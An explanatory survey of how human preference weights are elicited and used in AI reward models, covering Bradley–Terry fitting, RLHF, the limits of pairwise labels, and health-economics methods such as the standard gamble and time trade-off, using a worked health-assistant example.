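# Eliciting human preference weights for AI reward models and comparing them across people

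## What preference weights are and where reward models use them

A preference weight is a number that expresses how much an outcome, or one feature of an outcome, counts for a person relative to others. A traveller who takes the slower train when it saves at least 15 dollars per extra hour, and the faster train otherwise, values an hour at 15 dollars. Economists, health researchers and market researchers have measured such weights for decades. Reward models in artificial intelligence also involve them. Chatbot developers commonly fit a reward model, which scores the chatbot's outputs, to human judgements, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score higher. One answer may be more accurate and another more forthcoming, but each gets a single score. The scores therefore reflect some weighting of accuracy against forthcomingness, even if nobody has measured it.

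### Outcomes, preferences and utility functions

An outcome is anything a person can compare with something else, such as a holiday, a medical treatment, one answer from a chatbot, or the chatbot's behaviour over thousands of answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. A person who finds each at least as good as the other is indifferent between them. Most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains a person's choices, while a view popular among economists equates preferences with the choices themselves. The difference matters for reward models because developers mostly see choices, and a hurried choice may not match any considered judgement.

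A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the preferred outcome always gets the higher number. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (the person can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if the person finds C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, they find C at least as good as A). Completeness is more doubtful than transitivity when the outcomes are very different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is questionable whether a person should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

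### Two versions of a health assistant

Suppose a developer can change a health assistant, a chatbot that answers medical questions, in one of two ways. Compared with the present version, S, version P makes 1 fewer serious error per 1,000 answers, and version Q makes 10 fewer needless refusals per 1,000. A needless refusal is when the assistant declines to answer a harmless question. Ana values avoiding one serious error exactly as much as avoiding 20 needless refusals, so she would choose avoiding the error over avoiding 19 refusals. Ben values avoiding one serious error exactly as much as avoiding 4 needless refusals. These exchange rates are their indifference points.

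If we measure value in avoided refusals, each person's indifference point is their preference weight, which is 20 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Multiplying by these weights gives the value of each version.

| | Weight on one error avoided | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of S | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 | P |
| Ben | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 | Q |

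The arithmetic assumes that values are additive. This means that ten avoided refusals are worth ten times as much as one, and that the value of avoiding a refusal does not depend on how many errors the assistant makes. Either condition can fail. Someone who distrusts an error-prone assistant may care little whether it refuses, but start to care once it becomes reliable. The example still uses additive values because they make every later step easy to check.

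Ana and Ben agree on all the facts about P and Q but prefer different versions. Anyone with a weight above 10 prefers P, anyone with a weight below 10 prefers Q, and anyone at exactly 10 is indifferent. The table does not determine which version the developer should choose for the two of them together, because each row is in units of that person's own avoided refusals.

### Ordinal and cardinal data

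If a survey asks Ana only which version she prefers, she answers P. The developer learns only that her weight is above 10, because a person with a weight of 11 and a person with a weight of 1,000 would give the same answer. Such answers are ordinal data, which give the order of the options but not the distances between them. Cardinal data also include the size of the difference, as in Ana's statement that one error counts as much as 20 refusals.

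The numbers in an ordinal utility function represent only ranks, so their averages are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with two gambles, each an even chance between two prizes. The first gamble's prizes have utilities 2 and 4, and the second's have utilities 0 and 5, so the first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the prizes in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it the higher of the two.

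Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to work out the distances between a person's values for different options by offering choices that involve lotteries. Suppose we ask Ben, who ranks Q above P above S, what chance of getting Q, and otherwise S, would be exactly as good as getting P for certain. If his values are those in the table and he judges a lottery by its average value, he answers 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, his value for P. Version P is therefore four tenths of the way from S to Q on his scale. For Ana, who ranks P highest, Q is halfway between S and P.

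A scale built like this has an arbitrary zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all of Ben's values, or adding 7 to each, changes none of his choices, even among lotteries. In general, if u is a cardinal utility function for a person, so is a × u + b for any positive a and any b. This causes no problems as long as only one person is involved.

### Where the methods come from

Lottery questions became a standard tool of decision analysis, the practice of working through a hard choice by writing down probabilities and utilities. Health economists and drug regulators took up preference weights because nearly every treatment sets a benefit against a harm. Pignatti, in *ICH E22*, a presentation by a scientific adviser at the European Medicines Agency, writes the judgement that a drug is better than a placebo as an inequality:

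w × (benefit of drug − benefit of placebo) > v × (harm of drug − harm of placebo)

Here w and v are the weights on benefit and harm. A regulator who approves a drug without writing this comparison down still makes it implicitly. Ana's choice of P over Q has the same structure, 20 × 1 > 1 × 10.

Regulators use such studies today. *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), a notice of final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers medical devices from early trials to decisions after approval. It mentions an increase in industry-sponsored preference studies since the agency's first guidance in 2016. Submitting these studies is still voluntary.

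Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, infers weights from people's choices instead of asking for the weights directly. Respondents choose between products that differ in several features, and the analyst uses many such choices to estimate how much each feature counted. Health researchers adopted the method, and *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016), a task force report, describes its use to measure the relative importance of features of health care to patients, caregivers and physicians.

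The same statistical idea lies behind reward models. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that turns pairwise comparisons into scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that the formula reward models use is a binary logit, the simplest case of the choice models that Daniel McFadden brought into economics in the 1970s. An analyst who estimates what commuters will pay for a shorter journey and a developer who fits a reward model to chatbot comparisons are solving closely related problems, but the analyst usually wants the weights themselves, while the developer wants a score that a machine can maximise.

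### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps. People judge outputs of an AI system, usually by saying which of two is better. Developers fit a reward model to those judgements. They then train the system by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its outputs shift towards those that earn a higher reward from the reward model.

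*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. They could also rate the clips equally good or say they could not compare them, and the researchers left the pairs they could not compare out of the data. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour whose reward is hard to write by hand. The researchers asked for comparisons because in some domains people found them easier to give than absolute scores.

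Researchers next applied reward models to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written. For the reward model, they collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. In the final step, they trained the system to score highly on the reward model but subtracted a penalty whenever it drifted far from its earlier behaviour, because training hard enough for a high score can produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

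Later methods vary in their details but still compare answers in pairs. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, some interfaces let people mark how much better one answer is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but nearly all developers reduce these ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons, using the same formula for choices.

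### From comparisons to scores

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of answer A and r(B) for its score of answer B, both to the same prompt. The model assumes that the probability of a person choosing A is

Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the gap is 1, and the probability that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

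Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that people actually made look as probable as possible. For each comparison the training loss is

loss = −log Pr(chosen answer over rejected answer)

and the developer minimises its average over the whole dataset. With the gap of 1 above, a person who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and a person who picks B adds 1.31 (using natural logarithms), so a choice that contradicts the scores costs more than one that agrees with them. If 73 of 100 people pick A and 27 pick B, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, where predicted and observed frequencies match.

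The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes comparisons as identifying reward differences but not the level of the rewards. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. The size of a gap reflects how consistently people choose A over B. We can treat it as a measure of how much better A is only if we also assume that people choose more consistently when more is at stake for them.

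### Weights on features, on people and on cases

Writers on reward models use the word "weight" for several different things, which are easy to confuse. Ana's 20 is a weight on a feature of an outcome. The simplest reward model uses such weights explicitly, since its score is a sum of features, each multiplied by its weight. Liu and colleagues show that fitting this model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If the features were errors avoided and refusals avoided, a developer could get the ratio of Ana's two weights directly from the fitted model.

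Some reward learning before 2017 used hand-written features of this sort. In a language model, the features are the network's internal numbers, and none is labelled "serious errors". The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 of them for each prompt and answer. The score still reflects a trade-off between errors and refusals, but a developer has to infer it from how the score changes when the answers change. That single score also compresses many other things, which Lambert says include helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

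A weight on a person is how much Ana's preferences count relative to Ben's. The Bradley–Terry loss has no term for this weight and treats all comparisons as if they came from one source. If Ana labels three times as many pairs as Ben, her choices contribute three times as many terms to the average. Rawat concludes that pooling labels creates an implicit rule for combining people's preferences, that this rule depends on who was sampled and how, and that the result should not be treated as a neutral human preference. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Their disagreements presumably came partly from carelessness and partly from real differences in what they valued, and the loss treats both the same way.

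A weight on a case is how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate this with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 on their scale. A rival model has slightly better wording on the other two, worth 0.2 each. The rival wins on two of the three prompts, but its improvements total only 0.4, compared with 100 for the first model. Whitfill and Slocum avoid weights on people by assuming the preferences belong to a single party, the developer.

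Weights on cases enter RLHF because the final step maximises the average reward over all prompts. A prompt has more influence on the system if it occurs more often in the training data, or if the gap in reward between a good and a bad answer to it is larger. Neither its frequency nor its reward gap necessarily matches how much a person would care about getting that prompt right. Whitfill and Slocum tested whether trade-offs between prompts occur in practice by following 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but on 27 per cent of the prompts the loss ended higher than it had started. This was a single run, and a higher loss on a prompt does not always mean a worse answer. Still, the system came to fit some people's choices better and others worse, and the data contained no record of which of those prompts mattered more.

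## Deciding whether rankings are enough

Before collecting judgements, a developer must decide whether labellers, the people who judge a chatbot's outputs, should mark only which of two responses is better or also by how much. Marking only the better response takes less effort and is often enough for a single prompt. If people prefer answer A to answer B, the chatbot should give A, whether the preference is strong or slight. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because stretching or compressing its scores does not change which response scores highest.

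That argument works if the chatbot can give the best response to every prompt, but often it can't. Training that improves some responses makes others worse, so the developer must choose between models that do better on different prompts. Ranking the responses to each prompt may not be enough to determine which model is better overall.

### Why no method can rely on winners alone

Whitfill and Slocum proved that this problem has no general solution. They consider methods that use a dataset of prompts, pairs of responses and the preferred response in each pair to select one language model from those the developer could build. Every such method fails to select the model a person most prefers for some combination of preferences and available models, however large the dataset.

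A health assistant that receives only two prompts, equally often, shows why. The first prompt asks for a safe drug dose, and the current version gives a dangerous answer one time in ten. The second asks a harmless question, which the current version always refuses to answer. The developer can build version D, which fixes the doses, or version R, which fixes the refusals, but not both at once. As before, Ana counts one serious error as much as 20 needless refusals, and Ben counts it as much as 4.

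| | Value of D | Value of R | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | D |
| Ben | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | R |

Suppose Ana and Ben each label pairs of responses. Both pick the safe dose over the dangerous one on the first prompt, and the helpful answer over the refusal on the second. Their datasets are identical, and further labels only add copies of the same two rows. A method that receives identical data returns the same version for both, which is wrong for one of them. The general proof also uses two sets of preferences that agree within every prompt but weigh the prompts differently.

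Winners would not mislead if one version were better on both prompts, because Ana and Ben would both want that version and their labels would show this. The proof also does not cover rankings of whole models, because Ana could report that she prefers D to R. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose chatbots.

### Which features of the rewards matter

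A second theorem in the same paper describes exactly what a reward function has to get right. It assumes that a person's preferences over models are complete, transitive, continuous (small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference) and independent (if the person prefers one model to another, mixing both with the same third model does not change the order). Under these conditions the person values a model by a sum over prompts x and responses y:

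value of model = Σ (chance that the model gives y to x) × r(x, y)

A prompt that arrives more often, or matters more, has larger gaps between its rewards. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences over models exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x)

where a is a positive number shared by all prompts and b(x) is a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt.

The constants are harmless because every model has to respond to every prompt. Adding 50 to the reward of every response to the dose question raises the totals for D and R by 50 each. A developer may therefore centre each prompt's rewards on zero, or convert all rewards from dollars to cents, but may not multiply the rewards on different prompts by different numbers. Dividing Ana's rewards on the dose question by 5 turns her 20 into Ben's 4 and reverses her choice. Rescaling every prompt's rewards to have the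 same spread causes the same problem, because it erases information about which prompts matter more.

The theorem also affects which questions are worth asking. A person's preferences over models determine the answer to "Does fixing the dose matter more than fixing the refusal?", which compares two gaps. They leave open "Is this answer about doses better than that answer about headaches?", because it compares the levels of two prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts, because such responses tend to differ more in reward and labellers should make fewer mistakes. Such labels help choose between models only if labellers share a sense of level that preferences over models do not supply.

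Bradley–Terry scores do not determine these levels either. When Rawat applies direct preference optimization to the choice between keeping and replacing an engine, the recovered rewards are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage. Such shifts do not matter for a chatbot answering separate questions, but they do matter in a long task, where one action affects which situation comes next.

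### Inferring strengths from choice frequencies

The usual reply is that the Bradley–Terry model recovers the missing preference strengths. The impossibility proof assumes that labellers always pick the response they prefer, but real people are inconsistent, especially when the options are close. Under Bradley–Terry, a 60–40 split implies a reward gap of 0.4, and a 99–1 split implies one of 4.6. If Ana chose the safe dose more consistently than she chose the helpful answer, we could infer from her labels that she cared more about the dose.

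There is good evidence that people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee in which people chose the better option more often when the estimated difference in utility was larger. A small check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests the same for chatbot responses. Ten people repeated their judgements after three days and favoured the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent where they had first marked a response "much better" than where they had marked it "slightly better".

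But consistency also depends on how easy a difference is to see. Whitfill and Slocum contrast two pairs of responses. In one pair, the worse response differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, while in the other it gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would reject the worse response nearly 100 per cent of the time in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry would assign the two improvements equal importance.

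A Bradley–Terry gap measures the difference in value relative to the choice noise. Suppose a spelling mistake lowers a response's value by 0.1 and a labeller's judgement of it varies on a scale of 0.02, while bad advice lowers the value by 100 and judgements of it vary on a scale of 20. Both ratios are 5, so the labeller picks the better response 99.3 per cent of the time in each case. Collecting more choices would only estimate that percentage more precisely.

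Near-unanimous choices are a problem even when the noise is the same for every pair. With a gap of 5, the chance that 100 independent judgements all favour the better response is about 51 per cent. With a gap of 10, it is above 99 per cent. A unanimous result therefore does little to distinguish a large gap from one twice as large. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The paper adds response times, using a model in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold. In that model, the average time roughly halves when a large gap doubles, so response times remain informative even when choices are nearly certain. Response times might not help with the spelling mistake, though, because a labeller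 can spot it in a second but may have to read the medical advice slowly.

### One judgement per pair

Most datasets don't contain choice frequencies for individual pairs, because labellers usually judge each pair once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between chatbots, which collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. A reward-modelling dataset with N responses typically has only N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each response.

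They answer that a reward model computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, rather than estimating each score separately. Similar embeddings tend to get similar scores, so a thousand single judgements of similar dosing errors can substitute for repeated judgements of one error. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way recovers the true reward differences as the data grow, provided that the true rewards vary smoothly with the embeddings and the noise is logistic.

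Their error bound also shows that the method is least accurate for large reward gaps. To convert an error in a choice probability p into an error in the reward gap, they divide by p(1 − p). This multiplies the error by 4 when both responses are equally likely to be chosen, by about 150 at a gap of 5 and by about 22,000 at a gap of 10. They conclude that labellers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. A developer can then measure a large gap by adding up the smaller gaps between a very bad answer, a slightly less bad one and so on.

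So the usual reply is correct under two conditions. The noise must follow the assumed formula, with the same spread for every pair, and the developer must either collect repeated judgements or link the pairs through a shared model. The first condition is harder to check than the second because nobody observes utility directly.

### Dropping the logistic formula

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that, without assumptions about noise, choice frequencies do not reveal even which option a person prefers. Suppose x seems better than y by 1 on 60 per cent of occasions and worse by 4 on the other 40 per cent. The person chooses x more often, although x is worse by 1 on average. If the noise is symmetric, the person prefers the option they choose more than half the time. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, a higher percentage means a larger gap in value between the two options,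 but it does not give the size of that gap.

Several recent papers start from that last assumption and treat the link function, the rule that turns a reward gap into a choice probability, as unknown. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that the data can still determine the relative sizes of the gaps if there are at least three responses to a prompt and enough variety among them. Suppose a person picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent of the time, and A over C 80 per cent of the time. The first two gaps must be equal, and the third is their sum, so 80 per cent must correspond to twice the gap that 70 per cent does. The logistic formula would have predicted 84 per cent for A over C, so these choices would also show that the formula was wrong.

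This recovers the rewards up to one common scale and a constant for each prompt, which is all that Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem requires. Kallus tested the approach on simulated choices, moving the link function gradually further from the logistic. Direct preference optimization did well when the link was close to the logistic but got worse as it moved away, while a method that estimated the link from the data performed best throughout. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model gave similar results, although the methods that estimate the link were less stable there. Because a reward model supplied the true rewards, that experiment shows the effect of departing from the logistic formula but doesn't measure how far people actually depart from it.

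Allowing an unknown link does not solve the problem of the spelling mistake, because the noise must still be the same for every pair. Kallus also considers noise that varies from pair to pair, and assumes only that its median is zero. Any two reward functions that agree on every winner then fit the data equally well, and the scale generally can't be recovered for anything much more complex than a weighted sum of features. The developer then has only rankings, so the impossibility theorem applies again.

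*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids the need for preference strengths by changing what people compare. The method makes a small random change to the system, collects a batch of outputs from the old and new versions, and asks people which batch is better on average. It then moves the system towards the version that wins most of the votes. Zhang and Ying prove that this process approaches a point where further small changes bring almost no gain. Knowing which batch wins is enough because each judge has already weighed the prompts against one another. Ana and Ben, for example, would vote differently on batches from D and R. However, people may not average a large batch accurately, as Zhang and Ying acknowledge, and a small batch will often contain no example of a rare but serious error.

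### Between winners and full strengths

A developer can also ask labellers roughly how strong their preferences are. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" as ranges of the gap between two responses' rewards, and learns the boundaries between those ranges from the data. The resulting reward models predicted the label to within one level about 85 per cent of the time. A developer can use such labels to distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous advice, even if labellers are unanimous about both, but not to distinguish two improvements that both fall in the top category.

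Another possibility is to rank the improvements themselves. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, ordering comparisons by strength is enough to determine a utility function up to its zero point and unit. They tried three sources for that ordering on a dataset with four annotations per comparison. Using agreement between annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using annotators' own statements of strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did not help. The result for stated strengths is weak evidence against asking for them, because RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether a reward model puts the best response first, which a model can do without weighing prompts correctly.

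### When to ask for strengths

The right choice depends on what the developer will do with the answers.

| Task | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several responses to one prompt | Winners | Only the order matters |
| Choose between models when one is at least as good on every prompt | Winners | There is nothing to trade off |
| Choose between a few models that people can judge as a whole | Winners between models | The judge does the weighing |
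| Estimate weights on a few named features | Winners, if the pairs offer many different exchange rates | Each choice puts a limit on the weights |
| Train a model that gains on some prompts and loses on others | Strengths, or rankings of improvements | Winners within prompts do not show which prompts matter more |
| Choose between a safe response and a risky one | Strengths | The size of the possible loss matters |

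For the last row, suppose that in 99 cases out of 100 a risky response is better than the safe one by 1 point, and in the remaining case it is worse by w points. The risk is worth taking only if w is below 99. It is therefore worth taking for a person whose w is 10 but not for a person whose w is 1,000, even though both rank the three possible outcomes in the same order.

Strengths need not be exact to be useful. To choose between D and R, the developer only needs to know whether a person's weight on a serious error is above or below 10. One question comparing a serious error with ten refusals would determine this, but no number of questions about doses alone or refusals alone would.

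## Asking for points of indifference

An interviewer can find a person's exact weight by keeping one option fixed and changing the other until the person likes both equally. The standard formats differ in what the person gives up: a chance of a good outcome in the standard gamble, time in the time trade-off, benefits to other people in the person trade-off, and money in willingness to pay. In swing weighting, people instead rate whole improvements against one another.

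The format matters because each answer combines a person's preference about the outcome with their preference about what they would give up, as *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* points out. Two people may dislike a needless refusal equally and still give different answers because one dislikes risk more or has less money.

### The standard gamble

The standard gamble is a lottery question in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble on a better or a worse one. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* describes the usual medical version. The person can keep a chronic condition for life, or take a treatment that brings either perfect health or immediate death. The interviewer asks what risk of death the person would accept.

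If perfect health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and the person is indifferent when the chance of perfect health is p, then

value of the condition = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Someone who would accept a risk of death of up to 10 per cent therefore values the condition at 0.9.

For the health assistant, the certain outcome is a needless refusal, and the gamble leads to either a perfect answer or a serious error. Ana is indifferent between them when the gamble has a 0.95 chance of a perfect answer and a 0.05 chance of a serious error. On a scale from 0 for the error to 1 for the perfect answer, a refusal is therefore worth 0.95 to her. A refusal is 0.05 worse than a perfect answer and an error is 1 worse, so she weights an error as heavily as 1 / 0.05 = 20 refusals. Ben is indifferent when the chance of a perfect answer is 0.75, so for him a refusal is 0.25 worse than a perfect answer,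 and he weights an error as heavily as 4 refusals.

This gamble closely resembles a decision the developer has to build into the assistant, which is whether to answer or decline when an answer might be wrong. Ana would want it to decline whenever the chance of a serious error is above 5 per cent, and Ben only when it is above 25 per cent.

### Searching for the indifference point

Few people can name their indifference point straight away, so interviewers usually narrow it down through a series of choices. In bisection, each new offer halves the remaining range. Ana might turn down gambles with a 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 per cent chance of a serious error, then accept one with a 3.125 per cent chance. Her threshold must lie between the last two offers. That range is only about 3 percentage points wide, but her weight could be anywhere between 16 and 32, because it is 1 divided by the small threshold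 probability. Ben turns down the first offer and cannot choose at the second, so the interviewer finds his indifference point in two questions.

Another approach alternates high and low offers, narrowing the range from both ends, so the first offer is less likely to pull the answer towards it. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* used this method, which it calls a "ping-pong" search, to ask patients how many years of life they would give up for perfect health.

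A third approach starts with poor odds and improves them step by step. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 UK adults online about gambles between more and less satisfying lives. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2. Each time a participant refused, it fell to the next of seven lower values: 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million. Participants saw the odds as pictograms, alongside real comparisons such as a typical adult's risk of dying within ten years. The researchers placed the indifference point midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the last gamble refused and the first accepted.

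The spacing of the steps affects the estimated weight. In this procedure Ana would refuse at 1 in 10 and accept at 1 in 100, which puts her threshold at 3.2 per cent and her weight at 32 instead of 20. Ben would refuse at 1 in 2 and accept at 1 in 5, which gives him a weight of 3.2 instead of 4. The wide steps let Cooper and colleagues cover very cautious participants with few questions, but a developer who wants to know whether someone's weight is above or below 10 needs more steps around 1 in 10.

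### Attitudes to risk and misjudged probabilities

A person who dislikes uncertainty will demand a better chance of a perfect answer before giving up a guaranteed refusal. This raises the weight on errors even if the person's view of errors and refusals has not changed. That caution may belong in the weight if the developer is deciding whether the assistant should risk one answer, but it is harder to justify for a rule that covers thousands of answers. If the assistant gives 1,000 answers that each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious error, it will almost certainly make about 50 serious errors, so little uncertainty remains. The developer could ask Ana about that situation directly, by having her compare 1,000 refusals with 1,000 answers of which 50 contain a serious error.

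People also tend to treat small chances as if they were larger. This is one part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. In the version that Cooper and colleagues use, a person is indifferent when

w(p) × (value of refusal − value of error) = w(1 − p) × (value of perfect answer − value of refusal)

Here p is the chance of an error and w(p) is how heavily the person weighs that chance. Cooper and colleagues take a typical curve for w from an earlier experiment by Gonzalez and Wu. On that curve, a 5 per cent chance counts like 17 per cent. If Ana and Ben judged chances this way, Ana's answer would imply a weight of about 5 rather than 20, and Ben's a weight of 2.7 rather than 4. Ana's corrected weight is below 10, so she should prefer version Q, which avoids ten refusals, to version P, which avoids one error.

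People differ too much for one average curve to correct everyone's answers. The typical curve, extended to a chance of one in a million, gives a weight of 0.002, while the curve of Gonzalez and Wu's most extreme participant gives 0.03. The same difficulty arises when a machine learns from behaviour instead of answers. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a person's actions in one environment generally fit several attitudes to risk, even if the reward is known.

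### The time trade-off

The time trade-off avoids probabilities. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, give the standard wording. Life A is 10 years in full health followed by death, and Life B is 10 years with a described set of health problems followed by death. The interviewer asks which life the person would choose, and then shortens or lengthens Life A until the two seem equally good. If x healthy years are as good as t years with the condition, then

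value of the condition = x / t

A person who considers 10 years with a condition as good as 8 healthy years gives the condition a value of 8 / 10 = 0.8. Some studies instead record the 2 years given up, which gives the same value, (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8.

The formula assumes that each year counts equally. Someone who cares less about the distant future gives up the last years of life easily, which makes the condition look worse than it is. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, an answer of 8 years corresponds to a true value of about 0.84. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, makes the condition look better than it is. If people see the 10 years as already theirs and count each lost year double, they give up too few, and the true value is 8 / (2 × 10 − 8) = 0.67. Some people will not give up any time for a small improvement in health, so every mild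 condition gets a value of 1.

*Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) measured both effects in interviews with 150 members of the Dutch public. With 10 years as the starting point, 82 per cent were loss averse. Later years were given less weight by 37 per cent of people and more weight by 49 per cent, while 13 per cent weighted all years equally. Ignoring discounting would therefore bias different people's values in opposite directions.

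The interviewer then showed participants the values their answers implied and let them change those values. For each of the six conditions, more people lowered the value than raised it. The calculated corrections for loss aversion also lowered the values, but by more than participants did, and Lipman and colleagues suspect that their method corrects too much.

Years of life are a poor measure for brief events such as a short illness, and a single chatbot answer is even briefer. *Health-related quality of life anticipated with different management strategies* concerns fever during children's cancer treatment. In pilot tests, people could not make sense of the usual time trade-off for such a short illness, so the researchers instead asked how much of their remaining life people would give up to switch treatments, starting with a single day.

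The method does work for versions of an assistant that someone uses for a while. An interviewer could ask how many days with a flawless assistant, followed by no assistant, would be as good as 100 days with an assistant that makes one serious error per 1,000 answers. Ana might say 80 days, a loss of 0.2. For an assistant whose only fault is one needless refusal per 1,000 answers, she might say 99 days, a loss of 0.01. Her weight on an error would then again be 0.2 / 0.01 = 20.

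### Conditions worse than death

Some people would rather die now than live 10 years in a very severe condition. For them, shortening Life A to nothing shows that the condition's value is zero or less, but not how far below zero it is. Older studies used a different question for these conditions. According to Janssen and colleagues, that question often produced extremely negative values, and analysts then used arbitrary rules to fit them into a range ending at −1.

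The composite time trade-off, which Janssen and colleagues introduced, solves this by adding healthy years. Life B becomes 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the condition, and Life A becomes a varying number of years in full health. If x healthy years are as good as Life B, then

value of the condition = (x − 10) / 10

A person who finds Life B as good as 6 healthy years would give up 4 healthy years to avoid the condition, so the condition's value is (6 − 10) / 10 = −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, for someone who would give up all 10. The calculation assumes that the healthy years before the condition do not change how bad it is.

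Janssen and colleagues tested the method in interviews with 121 people in Rotterdam, who each valued ten conditions. Average values ran from 0.946 for the mildest to −0.104 for the worst. Of the participants, 95 per cent found the task easy to understand, but 60 per cent found it hard to say exactly where the two lives became equal. Participants took a median of 7 steps and 68 seconds per answer. In an earlier internet study with 6,222 participants, the medians were 4 steps and 17 seconds, and many people gave mild conditions a value of 0, as if they were no better than death.

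The internet study also used a more confusing version of the question, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of having an interviewer. It is still a warning for developers, whose labellers usually work online and alone. Interviewers can work remotely, however. Lipman and colleagues held 114 of their 150 interviews by video and found no difference in quality.

### The same people, two methods

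If the methods measured only how much a person values a condition, they would give the same number. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested this with students in Rotterdam and analysed 97 students' answers. The students imagined falling ill at age 50 with 20 years left to live. Each valued three fairly mild conditions by both time trade-off and standard gamble, with four bisection choices per question. The researchers also measured each student's loss aversion, weighting of probabilities and attitude to future years, and used these measurements to correct the values.

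| Condition | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Middle | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Most severe | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

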